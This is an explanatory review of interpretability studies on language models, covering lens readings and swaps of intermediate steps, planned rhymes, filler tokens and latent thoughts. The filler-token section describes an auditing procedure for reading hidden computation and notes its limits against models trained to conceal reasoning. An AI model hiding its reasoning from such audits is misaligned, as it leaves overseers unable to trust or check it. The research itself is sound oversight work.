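The researchers then tested fourteen tasks. The procedure barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammar and finding an answer in a given passage. But Sonnet became much worse at translation, summarizing, writing sonnets, analogies and trivia questions, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Many trivia questions need only one fact, and writing a sonnet is not a chain of lookups, so the procedure harms more than multi-step reasoning. The collapse on two-hop prompts would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

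A comparison on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is more informative because both conditions use the same problems. Sonnet's performance held up much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that a model with a chain of thought stores intermediate results in the text, so it depends less on hidden states to hold them. Writing out the steps also gives a model more chances to recover from an error, which could explain some of the difference.

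### From 21 to 42 to 49

Arithmetic prompts let researchers follow more than one intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. The Jacobian lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71 (on the scale of 0 to 100), 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

To check whether the model used these numbers at those depths, they replaced each one without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts whose first sum was 21, and over many others whose first sum was some other value v, then added the difference at a single layer:

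h′ = h + μ_v − μ_21

The replacement changed the answer to the one that v implies when it was made around layer 71, but not at earlier or later layers. For 42, the replacement worked around layer 79, and for 49 only near the end. Each number thus affected the answer at the same layers where the lens showed it. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because an error in the lens's directions wouldn't affect the averages.

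The researchers returned to coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5. The lens also showed "doubled" there, so the model seems to have combined "times" and "2" into one operation.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top output |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top output |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top output |
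| 7 → another number | depends on the number | the implied answer gains, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 → another number | depends on the number | almost none |

The first two rows are the best evidence against the idea that the swap inserts the final answer along with the intermediate value. Both swaps put in 63, but the model answered 133 in one case and 70 in the other, depending on which steps remained. If the direction for 63 already contained a final answer, the model should have given the same one both times.

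In the last row, exchanging the token directions for 4 and 17 had almost no effect, even though the model must have used both numbers to get 21. The model apparently does the first addition in a part of the hidden state that the lens doesn't cover, which is a limit of the method. The arithmetic results also failed to replicate on Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* attributes this to either a mistake in the replication or a weaker model.

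### Texas as a group of learned features

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, but took their directions from a separate network rather than from the vocabulary. They trained this network to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku using a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They inferred what each feature represents from the texts that activate it. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a group of features for Texas. When they suppressed this group and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" rather than "Austin".

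A learned feature can represent a concept that has a long name or no name, so this method avoids the problem with Tchaikovsky. But training the features takes a lot of compute, and someone has to interpret each one, whereas token directions are already labeled. Gurnee and colleagues also tried mapping computations with token directions instead of learned features. These maps were much less complete, because most of the influence on the output came from parts of the hidden state that no token direction described.

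A successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut. In the Dallas case, the model used both a shortcut and the route through Texas. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 to the score of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. After the swap, the 3 goes to "Sacramento" while "Austin" keeps the 1, so the model answers "Sacramento". Judged only by the top output, the swap would count as a complete success. Shortcuts could therefore contribute to many of the original answers even with a 70% success rate on two-hop prompts.

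### When the model outputs the bridge entity

Sometimes the bridge entity influences the output too much. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" in Llama 2 7B. The bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. Because "spouse" comes after "mother", the hidden states at "mother" are the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the upper layers prepare to output "Maria".

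The model ranked three candidate answers for each of 568 questions of this kind. Leopold (or his equivalent) came first in 52.3% of cases, Maria in 42.4%, and Mozart's own wife Constanze in 5.3%. Most of the errors were answers to the first hop alone, like Gemma's "Florida" in the question about Tampa. In such cases, a lens may show the bridge entity clearly even though the model never completes the second hop.

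Yu and colleagues traced these errors with a method they call *logit flow*. It divides the computation into the contributions of single neurons and uses the logit lens to measure how much each one raises the log probability of the output word s:

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Here h is the hidden state entering a layer and v is what one neuron in that layer adds to it. Summing these scores by layer and position shows where the support for a word comes from. Neurons in lower layers rarely promote the output word directly, so the method measures how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons in later layers.

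When the model wrongly answered "Maria", the position of "mother" had more influence than when it correctly answered "Leopold". According to Yu and colleagues, the last position picks up the information about Maria at around layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to find her spouse. Those layers make "Leopold" more likely, but the same information makes "Maria" even more likely. This partly agrees with Biran and colleagues' explanation that the second hop starts too late, and it adds that the bridge entity competes with the answer for the output.

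Logit flow doesn't change anything inside the model, so it isn't a causal test by itself. The researchers therefore also used activation patching, which replaces hidden states with those from another run and measures how the output changes. They report a similar pattern.

They then tried to fix the problem by adding *back attention*, an attention step that lets a low layer read the higher-layer hidden states from a first pass before the model runs again. It resembles back-patching, but the model learns which states to fetch. On the Mozart prompt, back attention fetched the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 and supplied them to layer 6 at the last position. With back attention at layer 6, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models improved by about as much.

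Some of this gain may come from extra training, since only one of the models compared here had a trained component added. A smaller experiment controls for this by training all its models from scratch on sums of two-digit numbers. A transformer with one layer got 83.8% right, one with two layers got 92.5%, and one with a single layer and back attention, which lets the layer use its own results, got 93.8%. Back attention thus raised accuracy about as much as a second layer did.

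## Decoding planned words and rhymes

Besides bridge entities, hidden states can contain information about words that come much later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line the model has barely begun. Early studies showed only that researchers could predict later tokens from a single hidden state. Further experiments are needed to show that the model uses this information, and still more to show that it plans.

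### Guessing tokens several positions ahead

The final hidden state at a position gives the model's next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single hidden state from the open model GPT-J-6B can also be used to predict the tokens after that one. Some of its methods approximated the rest of the computation with a linear map. Others inserted the state into a separate run and let the model continue from it. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's later output more than 48% of the time.

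That is a high rate, but much of ordinary text is easy to predict. If the state at "United" makes "States" likely as the next word, we can also guess that "America" will follow two words later, even if the model has computed nothing about "America" in advance.

This kind of lookahead fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens from the hidden states of three open models as the models continued samples of general text. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with each further token, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

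Researchers have also decoded broader properties of later text. Hanna and Ameisen describe one experiment that used Patchscopes to recover the topic of a paragraph the model was about to start, and another that probed the model's states on a prompt for attributes of the story it would write. In both cases, the researchers treated successful decoding as evidence of planning, whereas Pal and colleagues did not call their own results planning.

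### Prediction, preparation and planning

Prediction, preparation and planning are three claims of increasing strength. *Prediction* requires only that a hidden state correlate with a later token, as the state at "United" does with "America". *Preparation* requires the model to compute something at one position for use at a later one. *Planning* also requires the model's representation of a later word to influence the words it writes before that word.

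To show preparation, a researcher has to rule out that the information was there because it helped with the next token. Whatever points to "America" at "United" probably also helps the model write "States". But in the "Austin" example, the represented word doesn't help the model write "is", so using it two tokens later would count as preparation. Hanna and Ameisen cite a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues as work with this narrower focus on representations that don't help with the next token.

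*What's the plan?* and Hanna and Ameisen both divide planning into a forward part (leading to the future word) and a backward part (shaping the words before it), but their definitions differ slightly. Hanna and Ameisen require the model to represent a specific word or concept, while *What's the plan?* requires only that it represent some property of the future word, such as its sound. A model that represents the ending "-ight", but not yet a specific word such as "night" or "light", therefore plans forward by the definition in *What's the plan?*, but meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition only if a sound counts as a concept.

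### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The shortest plans cover two words. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) on prompts where the correct next word depends on a word the model has not yet written.

| Prompt | Next word | Word it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
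| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a", the more common article in English. Not knowing the later word doesn't explain these failures. On the prompts about numbers, for example, the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

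Hanna and Ameisen split the MLPs' outputs into learned features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Claude. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". When they set the "accountant" features to zero, the model wrote "an" less reliably. When they took prompts that a model had got wrong and multiplied these features by five, the models did much better on "an", even at 4B and 8B. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

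Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the direction for "accountant" simply overlaps with the direction for "an", so that strengthening one strengthens the other. They changed the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed, so that the change could reach the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. The model apparently goes from "accountant" to "an" through intermediate features, as we would expect if it works out the article from the noun.

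In the Spanish task, the features that represented the answer responded to the English word. A researcher who looked for "pulpo" in a lens's output might therefore miss the answer, even if the model already represented it as "octopus".

### Two couplets from Claude

A rhyme is a better test of longer plans because the first line of a couplet determines how the second must end but leaves most of its other words open. In the couplet about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" at the line break after "grab it", before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the second line. *What's the plan?* recounts that they could also inject a word that doesn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would end the line with it. The represented word therefore influenced how the line ended.

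Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit" and also removed the comparison that had led up to the rhyme. However, the evidence is a small number of examples from one model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed. Applying the same method to even a modest open model takes days of training on a powerful GPU.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar test with the Jacobian lens. Given the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, using the same coordinate swap as in the spider experiment, and the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

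"Fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", so the swap kept the rhyme sound and changed only which word would end the line. If the model had represented only that the line should end in "-ight", there would have been no particular word to swap. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is similar, because both words rhyme with the end of the first line.

The swap changed "coming" to "morning", just one word before the rhyme. This shows backward planning over a short phrase, but not whether "fight" had also influenced "Prepared to face the". "Morning light" is such a common phrase that the direction for "light" might directly raise the probability of "morning". Hanna and Ameisen's test, which holds other features fixed, could check this.

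A first line about a soldier also makes "fight" likely whether or not a rhyme is due, so the word's appearance in the lens is weak evidence of a planned rhyme on its own. One could check whether "fight" also appears after "The soldier marched into the rain", which keeps the soldier but removes the rhyme. The swap is much better evidence than the lens reading because it changed what the model wrote.

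Famous examples can become unusable as tests if models memorise them. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked for a rhyming couplet, wrote the lines about the carrot and the rabbit word for word. It may have memorised them from accounts of the earlier experiment. If so, finding "rabbit" in its hidden states would show that it was recalling a known text rather than composing a line to fit a rhyme.

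### Steering open models towards another rhyme

For *What’s the plan?*, researchers devised a cheaper test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They chose ten *rhyme families*, such as words in "-ight" and words in "-ain", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines per family to compute a *steering vector*, which is the difference between the average hidden states of two families, and kept the other 20 for testing:

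s = 1.5 (μ_target − μ_original)

h′ = h + s

Here μ is the average hidden state at the end of a first line, and h is the hidden state at the same position in a new couplet. The researchers added the vector at only one token and one layer, then let the model write the second line. They tried adding it at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it, and used whichever position and layer worked best.

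Steered models rhymed with the new rhyme family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the weakest at rhyming even without steering. Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

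To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. A model that sees only "And stood for years, enduring every" has no information about the rhyme, so if it writes "trick", the rest of the line must have led it there. In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme family about as often as normal lines led to theirs. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, though weaker in small ones.

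Changing the final rhyme by steering the last word of the first line may not show that the model planned the rhyme. Suppose the first line ends in "brick" and we steer that word towards "-ain". The model may then treat the line as if it had ended in "pain", and find a rhyme for "pain" only when it needs one. Replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt would have the same effect, and that would not prove planning. Steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, where we would expect the state to represent mostly the word itself.

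The regeneration test is harder to explain this way, since the altered last word is no longer in the prompt, but it has a different weakness. Lines that end in "night" and "light" may often be about darkness and the sky, so the average state for "-ight" could include a theme as well as a sound. A model steered towards night scenes might write "bathed in a golden" because of the theme, which would make "light" the obvious next word.

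A related experiment avoids the problem with the last word. The researchers used questions whose answers were nouns like "eye" and "heart", and steered the models from one noun to the other at the end of the question. The models then gave the new noun more often and changed "an" to "a" before it. The end of a question doesn't normally contain the answer, so the models must have represented something about the answer there. The steering worked in all 23 models. The experiment shows that small models can plan one or two words ahead, but not that they plan whole lines.

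### Late rhymes in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets in their five Qwen-3 models and got a different result for backward planning. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, had each model write the second line, and checked the rhymes against a pronouncing dictionary. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and "page".

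They then traced how the models produced correct rhymes. In the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", the 14B model began the second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line. Attention then copied the features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

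The model thus has the rhyme available from the end of the first line, but mostly retrieves it well into the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* found similar behavior in other small open models, which select the rhyme only when they generate it.

To test whether the rhyme features shape the line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original couplet's rhyme features by −3 at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models then often used the new rhyme, which meets the researchers' definition of forward planning. Accuracy reached about 40%, or 60% for vowels alone, which is reasonable given that the models rhyme only 60% of the time without interference.

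The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. If the model plans backward, these changes should make it easier to end on the new rhyme, such as "night" or "light" for "-ight". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the changed words did not make that rhyme easier to reach. When the model completed the steered line without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

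The researchers did find some shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, the 14B model had features for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". The researchers then activated such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The larger models sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream", but few outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted to it.

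### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui looked for the position where a model stores the rhyme. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed part of the second line, and let each of 14 models complete it. Then they trained probes to predict the rhyme word from hidden states at the line break and at later positions. On average, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break. Their probes had found nothing at that distance in ordinary text, but did far better on the couplets.

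Decoding was also more accurate at the line break than at the first few words of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy between the line break and the next token rose from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the difference was clear only in the largest models and could have been zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

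A probe can succeed here without finding a planned word. If the hidden state at the line break contains a copy of "fright" from the end of the first line, the probe can learn from the training couplets that "night" often follows "fright". Ma and Rui similarly caution that attention may have gathered the information at the line break without any later step using it.

So they ran a causal test. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break and "and hoped that". They replaced a single hidden state with the corresponding one from the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright". When they replaced the state at the last word, a model could complete the line as "and hoped that someone would appear". They repeated this for five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair and layer, and counted how often the completion rhymed with the inserted word.

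In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's state worked well in the lower layers and stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacing the state at the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the rhymes. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs, which ranged from 40% to 90% (95% interval 48% to 78%). In the 13 other models, the line break had almost no influence. The table shows the share of rhymes that changed when Ma and Rui replaced the states at all layers at once.

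| Model | Last word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Damage to the hidden states doesn't explain it either, since in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, or one of all zeros, rarely produced the new rhyme.

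Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the line break. When they changed only what these heads copied between those two positions, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. No single head had a measurable effect. Similar sets of MLPs also had no measurable effect, so attention seems to move the rhyme to the line break.

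These results concern where the model reads the rhyme from. They provide little evidence about backward planning, because the prompts already contained the first few words of the second line and Ma and Rui scored only the final word.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies of open models made different changes at different positions and used different criteria for success, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible.

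| Study | Change inside the model | Position | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What’s the plan?* | Adds an average difference between rhyme families | Last word or line break, whichever works better | The rhyme and the words leading up to it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Suppresses some rhyme features and boosts others | End of the first line | The rhyme, and earlier words that don't suit it better |
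| Ma and Rui | Replaces the whole hidden state | Last word and line break separately | The rhyme, but at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |

Most of the conflict between *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui disappears when we compare results at the same positions. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models in *What's the plan?*, and replacing the state there worked in most of the models Ma and Rui tested. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test the latter. *What's the plan?* still counts an effect at the last word as evidence of a planned rhyme, while Ma and Rui say that models with an effect there but not at the line break only condition on the word they have already read.

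Using steering instead of replacing states makes little difference here. Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering vectors on the largest model of each family, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break. Steering was more effective there than replacing states, with 85% to 95% of rhymes following the new rhyme family across layers 30 to 40, but it required far more data.

The disagreement about backward planning is more serious, because *What's the plan?* reports it in Qwen3 models too. The difference in results may come partly from the tests. When Hanna and Ameisen compared the original and steered lines, the first line was still in the prompt and the steering was still on, so the model could get the new rhyme from the end of the first line whatever the second line said. In the regeneration test, the model could get the new rhyme only from the second line, so even a small effect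 of that line's wording could show up, while Hanna and Ameisen's test might miss it.

The steering methods may also contribute. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their search rule identified as rhyming, and they acknowledge that the rule misses a fair number of them. An average over whole hidden states includes everything that differs between two sets of lines, which could make it more effective at changing the plan or could add a theme unrelated to rhyme. Running the regeneration test on lines steered with rhyme features alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

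Both studies also found that the model uses the rhyme late in the second line. *What's the plan?* found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. In four couplets, changing just these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the model's choice of continuation. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the next token only towards the end of the second line. Qwen-3 also retrieves its rhyme late. If this is typical, a plan may affect the last few words before a rhyme without shaping the whole line.

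It's unclear why Claude models seem to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have exhausted easier ways to improve. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on them to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" during training still receives the correct "an" as its next input, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when models train on text they have written themselves, as in reinforcement learning. *What's the plan?* found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it.

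### Rhymes as sounds

None of the three studies of open models used a vocabulary lens to find the rhyme. A lens might have missed it, since a model can represent how a word should sound without having chosen the word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents rhymes like "-ayed" by combining one feature for the vowel with another for the final "d", rather than using a single feature for the whole rhyme. The tokens that activate these features most strongly tend to be word fragments, with several spellings of the same sound.

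A lens ranks tokens, so a sound can only appear in it indirectly, as a small increase in the probability of many words. Suppose fifty words rhyme with "stayed", and the lens gives each a probability of 0.001%. If the sound features make each word ten times as likely, their combined probability rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, but each word still has only 0.01%, and all fifty may remain far from the top of the list. A researcher looking for "laid" would then find nothing, even though the model had represented the sound needed for the rhyme.

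Adding up the probabilities of all words in the rhyme family would make such a signal easier to detect, especially if the total were compared with that of words that don't rhyme. If the probabilities of "laid", "made" and "played" all rose, the model would probably have represented the sound, whereas a rise for "laid" alone would make it more likely that the model had chosen that word.

Rhyme words that span several tokens are even harder to find. Some of the features that Hanna and Ameisen found for "accountant" promoted only its beginning, "acc". A rhyme depends on the end of the word, so decoding the correct first token may not show whether the model represents the rhyme.

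## Decoding steps across filler tokens, latent thoughts and written reasoning

A model that answers right after a question can compute only at the prompt's token positions. It gets more positions if a user puts meaningless filler tokens before the answer, if developers train it to take its own hidden states as further input, or if it writes out its reasoning. A reader can't learn about the computation by reading the filler tokens or the raw hidden states, and written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of it.

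### Answers that improve with dots

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains of thought of commercial models with dots and found that the dots gave no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens like these, but only with training designed for the purpose. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent large models benefit from filler tokens without such training.

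In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for the hidden steps in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt had five solved examples, followed by a question in the same format, with filler (dots, counting or the alphabet) between the question and the word "Answer:". The table shows accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
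|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of an unstated name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. On the task of summing two facts, counting turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was only about 3 percentage points, so counting must also have turned many right answers wrong.

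The model has a full set of hidden states at every dot, and attention can bring information from the question into them. But dots don't give the model more layers for steps that depend on one another. If a value forms at layer 40 of one dot, later positions can use it only above layer 40, whereas a written number is fed back in at the first layer. Filler should therefore help most with work the model can do in parallel, such as looking up two facts. But it helped most on the equations, where each step depends on the one before, so this can't be the whole explanation.

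The kind of filler hardly mattered as long as it was orderly. On the one-fact task, accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered filler. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and very long filler eventually lowered accuracy again. Even a model as large as Qwen 3 480B improved only slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. The model could also produce the filler itself. It followed the format in 71% of attempts, and on those equations its accuracy rose from 29% without filler to 39% with 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25.

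### Two facts at different dots

When the prompt contains filler, the position that produces the answer takes less information directly from the question. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the share of that position's attention that goes to the question falls from 15.8% to 3–4%, while the filler gets 13–18%. Most of the rest goes to the instructions and solved examples. The filler positions attend to the question and to each other.

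Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, ranking only numbers. They used questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, each asking for the sum of two facts, and they report the best layer and position for each value. The first atomic number ranked highest in 79% of cases at the label "Filler:" (layer 50), the second in 58% at one of the dots (layer 51), and the sum in 88% at the answer position (layer 59). The two facts appear at almost the same depth but at different positions, as we would expect if the model looks them up in parallel.

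The reading of the sum at layer 59 is less informative, because that layer is so close to the output that the lens mostly shows the coming answer. The filler positions are a better place to look for the sum. Across all of them combined, it was among the top two numbers in 22% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. Both atomic numbers were in the top two more often when the answer was wrong (55%, against 34%), probably because the sum wasn't taking one of the two places. In most of these failures, the model had apparently found both facts but not added them. Questions about capitals sometimes failed earlier, since the capital's name was readable in 58% of correct answers but only 48% of wrong ones.

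A Jacobian lens gave almost the same results as the logit lens, with the same best layer and position for all three values. Its advantage in Claude's middle layers didn't appear in this test, where the values are clearest near the top of the network and the logit lens already works well.

On the equations, the researchers compared filler with a written chain of thought. With 25 dots, the values became readable across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over the dots. When the model wrote its steps, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. This fits the idea that filler lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, though the evidence is averaged charts for a single task.

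### Transplanting the filler

To find out whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues moved them between questions. At every layer, a transformer stores a *key* and a *value* for each token, which later positions use to decide where to attend and what to copy. Suppose the model has to add 62 to the atomic number of silicon in one run, giving 76, and to that of oxygen in another, giving 70. They replace the keys and values at the filler positions in the silicon run with those from the oxygen run. The question still mentions silicon, so if 70 becomes more likely, the model must be taking some of its information from the filler.

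On 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other run's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but matched the other run's in only 6%, so most changes removed the original answer without producing the other run's answer.

These effects are weaker than those of the successful bridge-entity swaps in Claude. One reason may be that the answer position can still attend to the original question, which contradicts the transplanted filler. The rise in rank shows that the filler influences the answer, but not that the filler alone determines it.

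A finer version of the test is more convincing. For sums of two facts with 50 dots, the researchers paired questions that shared one element and differed in the other. When the first element differed, transplanting all 53 filler positions (the dots and a few formatting tokens) improved the rank of the other run's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens could often read the first number improved it by 65. Transplanting the other 41 improved it by 12 and never changed the answer to the other run's. Results for the second number were similar. The positions where the lens could read a number were therefore the ones that mattered, which could not have happened if the readings were an artefact.

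### Reading hidden values without an answer key

In these tests, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. An auditor usually wouldn't, so they also built a procedure that proposes candidates from the hidden states. It has four stages:

1. Save the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the network, and subtract each token's average probability over all questions of the same set.
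3. Add up the results over layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the *judge*, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

For a token w, with P_n,t for its probability at layer n and position t, the total is

score(w) = Σ_n Σ_t [P_n,t(w) − average of P_n,t(w) over the questions]

The subtraction removes words like "filler" and "answer" to the extent that they appear on every question. When the filler consists of numbers, those numbers are also common to all questions, and subtracting their average sometimes hid the numbers the model was computing.

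One list begins with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5", "Np" and "uranium" further down. A reader who knows that boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93 can guess the two numbers. The judges, two Claude models, could also guess them without seeing the question or the answer.

The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For sums of two facts, both values had to be in the top two.

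| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Recovery ranges from 82% to 94% with the better judge and from 35% to 85% without a judge. The judge's contribution needs some scrutiny because the question contains the element names. If the hidden states only repeat "boron" and the judge adds the atomic number, 5, the procedure has recovered a word from the question rather than a fact the model retrieved.

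Brauer and colleagues ran three controls. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to around 1%, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. When they left only the numbers, Sonnet's accuracy on two facts fell to 36% for DeepSeek V3 and 73% for Kimi K2, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and 28% for Kimi K2.

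They conclude that the judge chooses among numbers in the list and uses the words to decide between them. This seems right for most cases, but 39% is well above the 1% in the first control, so Sonnet probably worked out the numbers from the element names on a fair number of questions.

The equations avoid this problem because they use made-up variable names and random numbers. In the example from the first table, the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. The middle value (81 in this example) was among the lens's top two numbers in 82% of cases. The starting value was there in only 2%, even though it was in the prompt, so the lens was picking up a computed result rather than repeating numbers from the question. When the lens missed the middle value, its top number was usually the next value in the sequence.

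An auditor would have a harder job than Brauer and colleagues, who chose tasks whose hidden steps have short names and used models that nobody had trained to conceal anything. They limit their claim to such conditions. The procedure also needs a set of similar questions to compute its averages, and for the addition tasks the judge's instructions mentioned a calculation and specified how many numbers to find. The method might miss a goal, a probability distribution or a computation disguised as ordinary token activity, and outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

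### Thoughts that stay vectors

Some developers train models to replace written steps with *latent thoughts*. The model takes the final hidden state at one position and uses it as the input at the next, without turning it into a word. That state then passes through all the layers again, so a latent thought adds depth as well as width, unlike a filler dot.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined two such methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps and gradually replaces those steps with vectors. CODI trains one model to reason both in written steps and in vectors, and trains it to produce nearly the same hidden state just before the answer in both cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six latent thoughts per question.

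The first experiment cut the latent thoughts short to test whether the models needed them. On two sets of logic puzzles, which ask whether something belongs to a category given a chain of "is a" statements, the models rarely needed any, giving nearly the same answers with none as with six. Models that wrote out their reasoning steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps.

This null result changes how an earlier finding should be interpreted. Coconut's developers had projected latent thoughts onto the vocabulary, seen probability on several branches of a puzzle and suggested that the model explores those branches in parallel. The latent thoughts may well represent several branches, but the model doesn't need them to answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the model may do some kind of search while it reads the question.

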